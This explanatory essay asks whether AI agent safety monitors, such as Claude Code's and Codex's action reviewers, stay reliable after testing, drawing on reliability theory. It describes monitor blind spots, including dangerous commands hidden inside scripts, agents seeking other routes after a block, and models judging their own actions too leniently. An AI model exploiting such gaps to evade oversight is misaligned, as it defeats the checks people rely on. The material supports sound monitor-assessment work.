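# Does a safety monitor that passed its tests stay reliable in deployment?

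## Monitors, test conditions and three meanings of independence

A safety monitor is a component that observes another system and raises an alarm when it classifies an action or state as unsafe. Engineers have long added monitors to complicated machines, such as an emergency braking unit in a car or a range check on a program's output. They do so largely because checking an answer is usually easier than producing one, so the monitor can be smaller and easier to verify than the system it observes. Developers of AI agents (programs in which a language model carries out tasks by running commands and calling software tools) now use monitors too, and test them before release. In deployment, the agent then encounters situations that the tests didn't cover. Whether the monitor remains as reliable as it was in testing depends a good deal on the sense in which it is "independent".

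### A coding agent and its reviewer

Anthropic's Claude Code is an AI agent that edits files and runs commands on a programmer's machine. In its original mode, it asks the user to approve each of these actions. Users accept 93% of these requests, according to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and many stop paying close attention. In auto mode, a second language model decides whether to approve actions instead. It reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls (the commands about to run). Software removes the agent's own prose, because it could lead the second model to a bad decision. The software also removes the results of earlier tool calls, because a web page or file can contain hostile instructions from an outsider.

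The reviewer judges whether the user authorised the action. More than twenty rules describe what to block, such as mass deletion, sending data outside the organisation or disabling logs. A request to "clean up old branches" does not authorise the agent to delete branches on a shared server. When the reviewer blocks an action, it gives the agent a reason and an instruction to look for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software stops the agent and hands over to a human, or ends the process if no human is there.

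OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar reviewer. According to *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026), the reviewer is separate from the main agent because training pushes the main agent to finish the task, so it may treat an approval step as one more obstacle. The reviewer rules only on requests to act outside a sandbox, a walled-off part of the machine. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, 720 reached the reviewer, which refused 7. The reviewer did not see the other 9,280, so an unsafe action among them would not appear in any score for the reviewer.

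### The main kinds of monitor

The oldest kind of monitor is the rule-based checker, which applies fixed conditions. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a mobile robot that compares its braking distance with the distance to the nearest obstacle its laser detects. Claude Code applies a checker of this kind before its reviewer, letting a fixed list of tools that cannot change anything, such as text search, run without review. Rules are predictable and easy to inspect, but they work badly on raw camera images, and no simple rule can determine whether a vague sentence from a user amounts to permission.

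Classifiers and language models can make such judgements. Those in the two coding products work from the visible record, which is whatever a monitor can see without access to the system's internals, such as inputs, outputs, tool calls and sensor readings. Other monitors look for signs of intent in the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they act. Anthropic treats the two approaches as complements. Rules about actions can still catch a model that conceals its reasons, and the chain of thought may reveal harmful intent behind actions that look harmless.

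Probes are small classifiers trained on activations, the numbers that a neural network computes internally as it processes an input. Ferreira and colleagues argue for using them in vision systems because two networks trained on the same data can react differently to a new input, and activations carry information about that reaction. Their survey also found that results varied with the layer and the dataset, and that there was no settled guidance on which to choose.

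### Misses, false alarms and the threshold

The miss rate is the share of unsafe acts that the monitor fails to flag, and coverage is one minus the miss rate. The false alarm rate is the share of safe cases that it flags. Two tests of Claude Code's reviewer give these counts:

| Cases | Blocked | Allowed | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted dangerous commands | 937 | 116 | 1,053 | Miss rate 11% |
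| Ordinary tool calls by employees | about 40 | about 9,960 | 10,000 | False alarm rate 0.4% |

The planted commands come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company hired 1,053 testers and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked 143 of these commands. The false alarm figure comes from an earlier evaluation, so the two rows do not describe the same version of the monitor under the same test.

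Many monitors produce a score and raise an alarm when it passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold makes the monitor miss less but interrupt more. In Claude Code, the wording of an instruction serves as the threshold. The reviewer is instructed to err on the side of blocking when it first gives a quick yes or no, and only the actions it flags go to a slower second review with written reasoning. The quick stage alone missed 6.6% of real dangerous actions and blocked 8.5% of ordinary calls. Adding the second stage cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. Because a monitor that blocks everything misses nothing, a miss rate means little without the false alarm rate.

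### States, situations and shift

The state space is the set of all states that the monitored system and its surroundings can be in. For a coding agent, that includes the files on the disk, the conversation so far, the available tools, any passwords left accessible and the condition of every server it can reach. Test cases come from a part of this space called the tested region. They also have a situation mix, which is how often each kind of situation occurs. Reliability engineers call this the operational profile.

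A miss rate is an average over a mix of cases, and it can change a lot when the mix changes. The version of Claude Code's reviewer that missed 17% of 52 real dangerous actions missed only 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to smuggle out data. With only 52 real cases, the 95% interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%, but even the low end is above the synthetic figure. The 17%, which Anthropic calls "the honest number", may still be too low, because the 52 cases include only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged afterwards, not dangerous actions that nobody noticed. In *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022) use measures that weight each situation by its probability in a stated domain of use, and they warn that a result holds only for that domain and that monitored model.

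Distribution shift is a difference between the mix of situations in testing and the mix in deployment. (Ferreira and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for cases where the inputs change but the correct answer for each input does not.) *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the shift can come from changes in the prompts, the model, the tools or the refusal policy. It can work in different ways, as three changes to a coding agent show.

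First, the inputs may get longer. In the study with paid testers, people blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% once they had answered 50 or more prompts. The automated reviewer's block rate stayed flat. So a shift that badly degrades one monitor can leave another unaffected, at least over sessions as long as those in the study.

A monitor can also become unreliable when the agent it watches gains new tools. A command to upload code is routine if the code goes to a team's private repository, but the same command causes a leak if the destination is public. A monitor that reads only the command may be unable to tell these apart, however well it scored in tests before the agent could publish anything. Anthropic later had its reviewer check whether the destination was public, private or trusted. Other organisations face this problem when a supplier ships an update.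 *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards institute NIST, records that workshop participants found it difficult to make sure they could monitor new features before those went live.

A retrained model is the least obvious of the three, because users may keep making the same requests. Popov and Strigini (2010) supply the notation in *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software*. The environment selects a demand *x* with probability *Q*(*x*), the monitored system π produces an output *O*(π, *x*), and the checker receives the pair (*x*, *O*(π, *x*)). Replacing π with a new version leaves *Q* unchanged but changes the pairs the checker receives, so the mix of situations it handles shifts.

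*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) shows that monitors that learn what an agent's healthy runs look like can do little better than chance when moved to another model. It measures performance by AUROC, the probability that a monitor scores a randomly chosen failure above a randomly chosen healthy case, where 0.5 is chance. Monitors calibrated on one small open model, Qwen 2.5 7B, scored 0.527 on another, Llama 3.1 8B. Recalibrating on Llama raised the score to 0.885, so Llama's failures were detectable and the old calibration was at fault. Monitors moved to a smaller Qwen model also scored at chance, but they scored only 0.556 even after recalibration, so that model may simply be hard to monitor.

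### Three things that "independent" can mean

Structural independence means that the monitor and the monitored system share no weights, training data, sensors or other parts. Verdict independence means that the monitor gives the same verdict on the same visible record, whatever the system's internals. Failure independence means that the monitor is no more likely to miss unsafe actions in situations where the system is more likely to take them. People easily confuse the three, but a monitor can have one without another.

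*Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) simulates a car driven by a neural network, with a separate monitor that brakes if a crash is imminent. The monitor has its own LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. It has no access to the network's workings, so two networks that produced the same motion and the same LiDAR readings would get the same verdict. The monitor is therefore structurally independent and verdict independent, but its coverage still depends on the network. Further training of the network may remove the hazards that the monitor handles well and leave the ones it handles badly, which would raise the monitor's miss rate even though nobody has altered the monitor.

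Conversely, sharing weights with the model it reviews does not necessarily bias a monitor. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had language models judge coding and tool-use actions. The models more often failed to report an action as risky or wrong when it appeared in their own earlier turn of the conversation than when the identical action appeared in a fresh context as a user's message. Telling a model that it had written the action did not by itself make it more lenient. The weights were the same throughout, so the bias came from the placement of the action and cannot be explained by structural dependence alone. Developers often evaluate monitors on fixed examples, which do not reproduce the placement that causes this bias when an agent reviews its own work in deployment.

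Claude Code's reviewer comes close to verdict independence by design, since the agent's private reasoning can reach it only through the commands the agent issues. Failure independence is more doubtful. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but read too much consent into the conversation. For example, when a user said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), the reviewer treated this as permission to overwrite the shared history. Vague instructions may also lead the agent to overreach. If so, the agent and reviewer tend to go wrong on the same requests, and removing the agent's prose from the record does not prevent this.

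Verdict independence is also not always desirable. A probe is designed without it, because its verdict should change with the model's activations even when the visible record stays the same. Ferreira and colleagues call independence a "double-edged sword" for monitors that read only a model's inputs, because these monitors are easier to build separately but have trouble predicting which inputs that particular model will fail on.

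### Why developers want to multiply

Safety-critical industries set targets too strict to confirm by observation alone. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites the US aviation regulator's figure of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Independence is attractive in practice because it would let a developer multiply two larger numbers that are easier to measure, the rate at which the system produces hazards and the monitor's miss rate.

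Suppose an agent attempts something dangerous once in 10,000 tool calls, and its monitor misses 11% of such attempts. Multiplying the two rates gives about 1.1 unstopped dangerous acts per 100,000 calls. Testers would need some 900,000 calls to observe ten of those directly. They would need only about 100,000 to observe ten attempts, stopped or not, and they could measure the miss rate separately with planted commands. Better still, the developer could retrain the agent, measure its new rate of dangerous attempts and keep the old miss rate.

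Terrosi and colleagues describe this reasoning for cars and call it "illusory". The product is correct only if the monitor misses hazards that the system itself produces at the same rate as it missed hazards in testing. The size of the error depends on how the two failure rates vary together across situations. Planted commands reflect the testers' idea of danger. The agent's own mistakes may be mostly of other kinds, and retraining may change them again.

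Structural independence comes from how the monitor was built, so it persists in new situations. Verdict independence can also persist if the monitor has no access to the internals, although tests can check it only on the records they include. The multiplication requires failure independence, which is a relation between two sets of errors under a particular mix of situations. Assessing a monitor that has passed its tests therefore requires knowing which of these three properties persist when the system enters other states, and whether they include the one that keeps the miss rate low.

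## Theory: why independence depends on the mix of situations

Reliability engineers faced the multiplication problem in the 1980s, when designers of flight control and other critical systems considered running several programs side by side. Separate teams would write the programs to one specification, and the system would act on the majority's answer. If the programs failed independently, a designer could multiply their failure rates and get a very low rate of joint failure at little expense. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985), Eckhardt and Lee worked out what that independence would require. Their result also applies, with small changes, to a monitor and the system it watches.

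### What "difficulty" means

Eckhardt and Lee imagine the population of programs that teams might write to a given specification. On any input *x*, a proportion θ(*x*) of these programs gives a wrong answer. Later authors call this proportion the difficulty of *x*. The word is slightly misleading, because θ(*x*) also depends on the teams. Teams with different training or another programming language would produce a different population of programs, which would change θ.

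Suppose two teams write their programs without any contact. On a given input *x*, both programs fail with probability θ(*x*)², so at that input the failures are independent. But nobody knows which input will come next, and this uncertainty makes the failures dependent. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two similar coins. Each coin lands tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. The two conditions are equally likely, and the same one always applies to both coins. Each coin therefore lands tails half the time. If they were independent, both would land tails in 25% of tosses, but they do so in 26%. One tail is evidence that the 0.6 condition applies, which makes a second tail more likely.

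For a pair of programs, the true rate of joint failure exceeds the product of their individual failure rates by the variance of the difficulty θ over the inputs. The programs therefore fail independently only if every input that occurs in use is equally difficult. A low failure rate doesn't make them independent. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an example with five inputs. One input makes up 99% of use, and no program fails on it. The other four are rare, with difficulties between 0.1 and 0.7. A randomly chosen program fails on 0.58% of demands. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together on about 0.0034% of demands, but they do so on 0.37%, roughly 110 times as often. When one program fails, the other also fails almost two-thirds of the time.

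### The covariance formula

A monitor does a different job from the system it watches, so a single difficulty function can't describe both. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs developed by different methods, each with its own difficulty function. Their version fits a monitor if *a*(*x*) is the chance that the system acts unsafely in situation *x*, and *b*(*x*) is the chance that the monitor would miss an unsafe act there. An undetected unsafe act then occurs in *x* with probability *a*(*x*)*b*(*x*). The overall rate of undetected unsafe acts is E[*ab*], where E is the average over the situation mix.

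The covariance of *a* and *b* is defined as E[*ab*] − E[*a*]E[*b*]. It is positive if the two tend to be high in the same situations, and negative if one tends to be high where the other is low. Rearranging the definition gives the central formula:

E[*ab*] = E[*a*] × E[*b*] + Cov(*a*, *b*)

A developer who multiplies the two average rates gets the product on the right, which is off by the covariance. The two rates and the covariance are all averages over the situation mix, so a new mix can change any of them. The failures are independent when the covariance is zero, and it may be zero under one mix and large under another.

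Dividing by E[*a*] gives the miss rate on the system's own unsafe acts:

miss rate = E[*b*] + Cov(*a*, *b*) / E[*a*]

This rate weights each situation by the number of unsafe acts the system commits there. Planting unsafe acts evenly across the mix measures only E[*b*]. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) expresses the difference as a ratio for AI models that write software (builders) and AI models that check it (checkers). The ratio is the checker's miss rate on the builder's own flaws divided by its miss rate on flaws planted independently of the builder. A value of 1 indicates independence, and a higher value means the two tend to fail together.

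There are good reasons to expect a positive covariance. If ambiguous requests and other sources of difficulty make both the agent's task and the monitor's task harder, *a* and *b* rise together and the covariance can't be negative. Ghanem argues that a shared model family or shared training data increases the covariance. A model that tends to write a certain flawed pattern probably also classifies that pattern as normal, so a checker built from the same material will tend to let it pass. Buying the checker from another vendor solves only part of the problem, since vendors train on much of the same public data. The argument is plausible, but Ghanem presents it as a hypothesis that nobody has yet tested directly across building, defending and attacking software.

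Structural independence would remove the shared origin, but some situations would still be hard for both components. Eckhardt and Lee found positive dependence even though their model assumes completely separate development. Littlewood and Miller showed that diverse methods can in theory do better than independence if each component is strong where the other is weak. Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming this in a real application.

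There is an exception. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2004) point out in *The impact of ‘difficulty’ variation on the probability of coincident failure* that two components fail independently if difficulty does not vary for one of them, however it varies for the other. A monitor that missed 5% of unsafe acts in every situation would have zero covariance with any system under any mix. To rely on this, a developer would have to know that *b* is the same in situations the tests did not cover.

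### From populations to one pair

Eckhardt and Lee's difficulty is an average over programs that teams might have written, whereas a developer has one system and one monitor. The formula still applies to such a pair. For two specific programs, each of which always responds the same way to a given input, Littlewood and colleagues replace each difficulty with a 1 where the program fails and a 0 where it succeeds. The joint failure rate is still the product of the averages plus a covariance, and the only remaining uncertainty is which input comes next. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so *a*(*x*) and *b*(*x*) can lie anywhere between 0 and 1 even when the models are fixed.

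The prediction about the sign does not carry over to a particular pair of programs. Eckhardt and Lee note that two programs may fail on entirely separate inputs, and so never fail together, even if they come from a population whose pairs are independent on average. The theory gives a reason to suspect that a given monitor shares its system's weak spots. Finding out whether it does requires measuring the pair, and the result will hold for the mix of situations used in the measurement.

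### A worked example with two regions

Suppose that throughout the tested region, an agent acts unsafely in 2% of cases and its monitor would miss 5% of unsafe acts. Neither rate varies, so their covariance is zero and undetected unsafe acts occur at the product of the two rates, 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001. A careful test in this region would correctly show that the failures are independent.

In deployment, 10% of cases then fall in a new region, where the agent acts unsafely 20% of the time and the monitor would miss half of its unsafe acts. Within this region, too, both rates are constant and failures are independent. Over the whole mix, the average of *a* is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.038, and the average of *b* is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.095. Their product is 0.0036. The true joint rate is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.0109, three times as high, and the difference of 0.0073 is the covariance.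 The monitor misses 0.0109 / 0.038, or about 29%, of the agent's own unsafe acts.

The developer could underestimate the joint rate in several ways. Keeping both test figures gives 0.001, which is too low by a factor of eleven. Measuring the agent's new rate of unsafe acts but keeping the monitor's old 5% miss rate, as the multiplication argument seems to allow, gives 0.0019, still nearly six times too low. Retesting the monitor with planted acts spread evenly over the new mix gives a miss rate of 9.5% and a joint rate of 0.0036, which is still about three times too low. To find the remaining error, the developer has to measure how often the monitor misses unsafe acts that the agent itself commits, because these are not spread evenly. The new region supplies a tenth of the cases, but about half of the agent's unsafe acts and 92% of the undetected ones.

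Changing the share of cases in the new region, and nothing else, gives the following:

| Share of cases in the new region | Average *a* | Average *b* | Product | True joint rate | Miss rate on the agent's own acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.020 | 0.050 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 | 5% |
| 1% | 0.022 | 0.055 | 0.0012 | 0.0020 | 9% |
| 10% | 0.038 | 0.095 | 0.0036 | 0.0109 | 29% |
| 50% | 0.110 | 0.275 | 0.0303 | 0.0505 | 46% |
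| 100% | 0.200 | 0.500 | 0.1000 | 0.1000 | 50% |

Putting even 1% of cases in the new region nearly doubles the miss rate. Independent failures don't guarantee a good monitor, however. In the last row, every case falls in the new region, so the covariance is zero again and multiplying the failure rates gives the right result, yet the monitor misses half of all unsafe acts.

The miss rate could also have fallen in deployment. If the monitor missed only 1% of unsafe acts in the new region, the covariance would be negative at a 10% share, and the miss rate on the agent's own acts would fall to about 3%, below the 5% found in testing. The formula therefore implies that deployment can raise or lower the miss rate, and that results from the tested region aren't enough to tell which will happen.

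Dividing the state space into regions and testing each one helps, but the developer has to combine the results correctly. Popov and Strigini warn against averaging a checker's coverage across classes of demand, weighted by how often each class occurs. In the 10% case, that method gives coverage of 90.5%, while the true figure is 71%, because unsafe acts are concentrated in the region where coverage is poor. The correct weights are each region's share of the unsafe acts, but a developer who could count all of those acts would have little need for the estimate.

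The rates may also vary within a region. Littlewood and colleagues split the covariance for two specific programs into a part from differences between classes of demand and a part from differences within them. The second part is zero in the example only because both rates are constant in each region. Real classes, such as "requests that involve deleting files", contain easy and hard cases, and the same cases may be hard for both components.

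A developer who knows how the monitor performs in each region, but has only an overall rate for the system, can still calculate a worst case. Bishop and colleagues had a similar problem with a nuclear reactor's protection system. They had failure rates for one channel's hardware on each of fewer than twenty types of demand, but only an average for the software in the other channel. Their method assigns as many software failures as possible to the type of demand where the hardware is weakest, then to the next weakest. In the 10% case, this puts all the agent's unsafe acts in the new region, which gives a joint rate of 0.019 and a miss rate of 50%. The method requires knowing the monitor's performance in every region, including untested ones.

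### Why verdict independence does not fix the miss rate

*b*(*x*) depends on the system as well as the monitor, which is why a monitor can give perfectly consistent verdicts and still become unreliable.

Take a monitor that reads only the visible record, and let *m*(*r*) be the chance that it misses an unsafe act whose record is *r*. Verdict independence keeps *m*(*r*) fixed when the internals change, even in untested states. But a single situation can lead to many different records, depending on what the system does. The miss rate in situation *x* is therefore an average:

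*b*(*x*) = sum over *r* of P(*r* | unsafe act in *x*) × *m*(*r*)

The internals determine the probabilities that weight *m*, although they do not appear in *m* itself. Changing the internals changes which records the unsafe acts produce, and so changes the average.

Suppose a coding agent's monitor misses 2% of dangerous deletions when the command appears in plain form, and 40% when the agent has placed it inside a longer script. If nine in ten of the agent's dangerous deletions are in plain form, the overall miss rate is 5.8%. If the agent is then retrained and starts placing half of them inside scripts, the overall miss rate rises to 21%, even though users make the same requests, the agent acts unsafely just as often, and the monitor would return the same verdict as before on every record. The formula with *a* and *b* still holds, but with a new *b*.

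Popov and Strigini conclude that coverage is a property of the checker and the system together, and can't be defined for a checker alone. Their example is a program that must compute the sine of *x* to within 5%. The checker raises an alarm if the output is above 1, or if it exceeds *x* by more than a small margin. If one faulty program returns 1.2 when *x* is 1 and another returns 0.5, both are wrong, because the correct answer is about 0.84. The same checker catches every such error by the first program and none by the second. Popov and Strigini add that their argument holds whether or not the checker can see the program's internal state.

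In their model, a change in either the demands or the system's faults can move coverage to any value between 0 and 1, though they consider the extremes unlikely. They object that people who apply a coverage figure to new conditions rarely give any argument for how large the error might be.

Such an argument exists for some tests, such as those in which engineers expose computers to stronger radiation than they will meet in use to see how they cope with cosmic rays. If the radiation has the same mix of types and strikes the same places as in use, faults become more frequent but there is no reason to expect different kinds of fault, so the measured coverage should also hold in use. The coverage might differ if a second fault arrives before the computer has recovered from the first, which engineers can check for by measuring fault frequency and recovery time.

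Deliberately inserted software bugs offer no such assurance, because the chance that a checker catches them may be unrelated to the chance that it catches the bugs already in the program. Even a ranking of several products by how they respond to the same inserted bugs may be wrong. Planted unsafe acts are much more like the inserted bugs than the radiation, since no physical law makes the agent's own unsafe acts follow the same distribution as the planted ones.

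Popov and Strigini's model also shows how improving a system can increase the number of undetected failures. Say a program fails on 10 demands in every 1,000 and the checker catches 9 of the failures. A repair removes 8 of those 9 but introduces 2 new failures that the checker misses. The program now fails on only 4 demands, but undetected failures have risen from 1 to 3 and coverage has fallen from 90% to 25%. If the repair had introduced no new failures, coverage would still have fallen, from 90% to 50%, while undetected failures stayed at 1. Falling coverage therefore does not always mean greater danger. Terrosi and colleagues raised the same possibility for cars, and their simulation, discussed later, tracks one monitor's coverage as the network receives more training.

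Verdict independence is useful here because it keeps *m*(*r*) fixed. A developer who has measured *m* for plain commands and for scripts can reuse both figures after retraining and needs only the new proportions. But these must be the proportions among all the agent's unsafe acts, including those the monitor missed, and the monitor's alarms under-represent the kinds it misses most often. If the new agent produces kinds of record that the tests did not include, *m* is also unknown for them.

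### What diversity gives without independence

A monitor can still be useful without independence. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, call the negative reading of the theory "somewhat unfair". Engineers can't multiply the failure rates, but a second component may still prevent most of the failures. In the 10% case above, the monitor stops about 71% of the agent's unsafe acts, which is much worse than the 95% seen in testing but still much better than having no monitor.

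Popov, Povyakalo and colleagues (2014), in *Software diversity as a measure for reducing development risk*, go further and call lack of independence "irrelevant", because only the failure rate of the finished system matters. They cite Knight and Leveson's experiment, in which pairs of programs failed together about 30 times as often as independence predicts but 64 times less often than a single program. They also point out that a pair that fails only when both programs fail can't fail more often than either one alone. Likewise, for a monitor, E[*ab*] can't exceed E[*a*], since *b* is at most 1.

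That guarantee assumes that adding the monitor leaves *a* unchanged. This assumption is often reasonable for physical protection systems. It is less reasonable when a coding agent tries another route after being blocked, or when a user hands over riskier work because a reviewer is switched on.

Popov and colleagues also identify one kind of multiplication that remains valid. If two teams develop programs independently, and each has a 32% chance of producing one that is too unreliable, the chance that the pair is too unreliable is at most 0.32 × 0.32, or about 10%. This works because separate development can make one team's chance of producing a bad program independent of the other's, even though the programs' failures are not independent. Structural independence therefore helps at the planning stage. The rule applies less directly to a monitor, because its reliability depends partly on the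 system it is paired with. Littlewood and Rushby base a related result on the chance that a simple component, which they call "possibly perfect", will never fail.

The defence of diversity and the criticism of multiplication are compatible because they apply to different decisions. A developer deciding whether to add a monitor can rely on the general case for diversity, provided that the monitor doesn't encourage riskier behaviour. But the developer needs evidence about the particular monitor, the system and the situations that will arise in deployment to tell a regulator that no more than 5% of unsafe acts will get past the monitor. Littlewood and colleagues make the same distinction for redundant software. They recommend diversity for improving reliability, but warn that it gives little help in assessing how reliable a particular system is.

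## Theory: bounds on misses in untested states

Developers rarely know the covariance between a system's unsafe acts and its monitor's misses, and they can't measure it in states they haven't tested. They can still calculate an upper limit on undetected unsafe acts if they make some other assumption instead. Weak assumptions give limits that are easy to defend but seldom low enough to be useful. Stronger assumptions can give limits that cover every state, tested or not, but what they assume about the monitor or the system may turn out to be wrong.

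### Assuming nothing about dependence

An undetected unsafe act requires both the system and the monitor to fail, so it can't occur more often than either failure. In the notation of the covariance formula, E[*ab*] is at most the smaller of E[*a*] and E[*b*]. Littlewood and Povyakalo (2012), in *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system*, place the worst case, where E[*ab*] equals this bound, at one end of a spectrum for systems with two redundant components, or channels. At the other end, the channels never fail together. Independence is a single point in between, so they consider it unrealistic to claim exact independence.

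The coding agent attempts something dangerous once in 10,000 tool calls, and its monitor misses 11% of attempts. Under independence, 1.1 dangerous acts per 100,000 calls would go undetected. In the worst case, 10 would, the same as with no monitor. The monitor lowers this worst-case limit only if its miss rate is below the system's rate of unsafe acts. For example, attackers might be able to make an agent misbehave in 20% of cases. If the monitor would miss 5%, undetected acts could make up at most 5% of cases.

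The two rates also have to be the ones that apply in deployment. In the two-region example above, the test figures of 2% and 5% would put the limit on the joint rate at 2%, but the true rate was 5% once half of the cases came from the new region.

### Reweighting the test results

A developer can do better by limiting how far deployment may differ from the test. For this purpose, count only unsafe acts and sort them into kinds, such as plain deletions and deletions inside scripts. Suppose that no tested kind is more than *w* times as frequent in deployment as it was in the test, and that a share *e* of the unsafe acts in deployment are of kinds that the test did not include. Then:

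deployed miss rate ≤ *w* × tested miss rate + *e*

Each tested kind contributes its share of the acts times its own miss rate. No share has grown more than *w*-fold, so the tested kinds together contribute at most *w* times the old miss rate. At worst, the monitor misses every act of an untested kind, which adds *e*.

Suppose a monitor catches all of 3,000 planted unsafe acts. If its true miss rate were *q*, it would have a (1 − *q*)^*N* chance of missing none in *N* independent tests. The 95% upper limit on *q* is the value that makes this chance 5%. For 3,000 tests, that limit is close to 0.1%. If *w* is 5 and *e* is 2%, the deployed miss rate is at most 5 × 0.1% + 2% = 2.5%. Ten times as many tests of the same kinds would lower this limit only to 2.05%, and it would stay above 2% however many were added.

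*Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) works out the limit for kinds of demand that were tested, with nuclear protection systems in mind. In its example, a system passes 3,000 tests spread over five classes of demand, but only six of the tests belong to the rarest class. If that class grows from 0.2% of demands to 10.2%, *w* is 51, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 0.1% to 5.1%, about what 59 passed tests drawn from the new mix would give. An exact calculation gives 4.0%. The limit is so high because a system that failed on 39% of demands in the rare class would still have a 5% chance of passing all six tests.

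Extra tests solve this problem cheaply if the developer can name the classes in advance. These are the limits when any one class may gain up to ten percentage points:

| Failure-free tests | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|
| 3,000, as originally planned | 4.0% |
| 3,300, with 300 more in the rarest class | 0.23% |
| 4,500, with 300 more in every class | 0.10% |

The same method can't reduce *e*, because nobody can add tests for a kind of unsafe act they haven't thought of.

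The bound also requires the miss rate within each kind to stay the same. The miss rate for "deletions inside scripts" would rise if a retrained agent began to write longer scripts that were harder for the monitor to judge. Such changes are less likely within narrower kinds. If every distinct visible record were its own kind, verdict independence would keep each miss rate fixed, but the tests would include hardly any of the records that occur in deployment, so *e* would be close to 100%. Broader kinds make *e* smaller, but they group together acts that the monitor may handle differently.

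Both *w* and *e* describe unsafe acts in deployment, including those that nobody notices, so a developer usually has to argue for their values. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) proves a related limit on testing models whose behaviour depends on a hidden internal condition, or trigger, that is rare in evaluation but common in deployment. If each of *m* tests has a chance ε of including the trigger, the worst-case expected error of any estimate of deployment risk is at least a constant times (1 − ε)^*m*, the chance that no test includes the trigger. With a trigger chance of one in 10,000, that factor is still 74% after 3,000 tests. The theorem is about a model's risk, not a monitor's misses, but tests also cannot distinguish two monitors that differ only on untested kinds.

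The 0.1% figure holds only if the tests are independent. Reactor engineers can meet this condition by resetting the protection system to the same initial state after each simulated emergency. Testers of AI agents often write planted acts from templates, so 3,000 variations on thirty templates may provide little more information than thirty tests. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, derive limits that apply when no test fails and allow for doubt about independence.

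Reweighting helps little when a monitor already misses many planted acts. Claude Code's reviewer missed 11%, which gives a limit of 57% with the same *w* and *e*.

### A monitor that might be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby avoid the covariance by assessing the probability that the second component can fail at all, instead of its failure rate.

The idea came from the protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station that one of them had helped to assess. Two channels can each shut the reactor down. The primary channel runs about 100,000 lines of software, too many for anyone to claim it has no faults. Its target was therefore to fail on no more than one demand in 1,000, and engineers ran 5,000 simulated demands to support that figure. The secondary channel is hard-wired and much simpler. Its engineers might plausibly claim that the design has no faults and will never fail, although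 a regulator would want to attach a probability to that claim.

A component is "perfect" in this sense if it never commits a critical failure, however long it runs. Let *p*A be the chance that the primary channel fails on a random demand, and *p*B the probability that the secondary channel is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby prove that:

P(both channels fail) ≤ *p*A × *p*B

The proof works without assuming that the channels fail independently. Both can fail only if the primary channel fails and the secondary one is imperfect. An imperfect secondary channel might still work when the primary one fails, but the proof assumes the worst case, in which it always fails too. Whether the secondary channel is perfect is a fixed fact about its design, so it gives no information about which demand comes next or whether the primary channel will fail on it. The probability that the primary channel fails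 and the secondary one is imperfect is therefore the product of the two probabilities. In terms of the covariance formula, the proof replaces the varying *b*(*x*) with a constant, 0 for a perfect channel and 1 for an imperfect one, so the covariance is zero.

The rate of undetected unsafe acts is at most the system's rate of unsafe acts times the probability that its monitor is imperfect. Suppose an agent acts unsafely in 3.8% of cases, as in the two-region example with a tenth of cases in the new region, and its monitor has a 1% chance of being imperfect. Undetected unsafe acts then occur in at most 0.038% of cases. If the mix of situations changes, the developer has to measure the rate of unsafe acts again, because it can change too. The 1% stays the same because perfection covers every possible execution, including those in untested states.

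The 0.038% limit is an average over two possibilities. Either the monitor is perfect and stops everything, or it is imperfect and may let through the full 3.8%. The two are weighted by an assessor's confidence in how engineers built and checked the monitor. Because the limit is an average, it does not predict how often this particular monitor will fail.

Evidence about one channel may also affect confidence in the other. If the primary channel fails in testing, an assessor may suspect that the developers misunderstood the requirements for both. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a term *C* for faults common to the two channels. With *C* at 10⁻⁵, *p*A at 10⁻³ and *p*B at 10⁻², the limit is about 2 × 10⁻⁵. The limit cannot fall below *C*, so improving the channels soon stops helping. If *p*A and *p*B were both 10⁻⁴, their product would be 10⁻⁸, but the limit would still be about 10⁻⁵. UK guidance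 for civil nuclear systems recommends claiming no less than 10⁻⁵ for common faults.

### False alarms and badly chosen properties

A monitor can also intervene when nothing is wrong. By similar reasoning, Littlewood and Rushby show that the false alarm rate is at most the probability that the monitor is imperfect in this respect, times the rate at which an imperfect monitor would raise false alarms. False alarms can happen at any time, while a miss can do harm only on the rare occasions when the system acts unsafely. A one-in-1,000 chance of imperfection may therefore be good enough for misses, while false alarms may require one in a million. The requirement is less strict if false alarms do little harm, or if tests show that even an imperfect monitor would seldom raise them.

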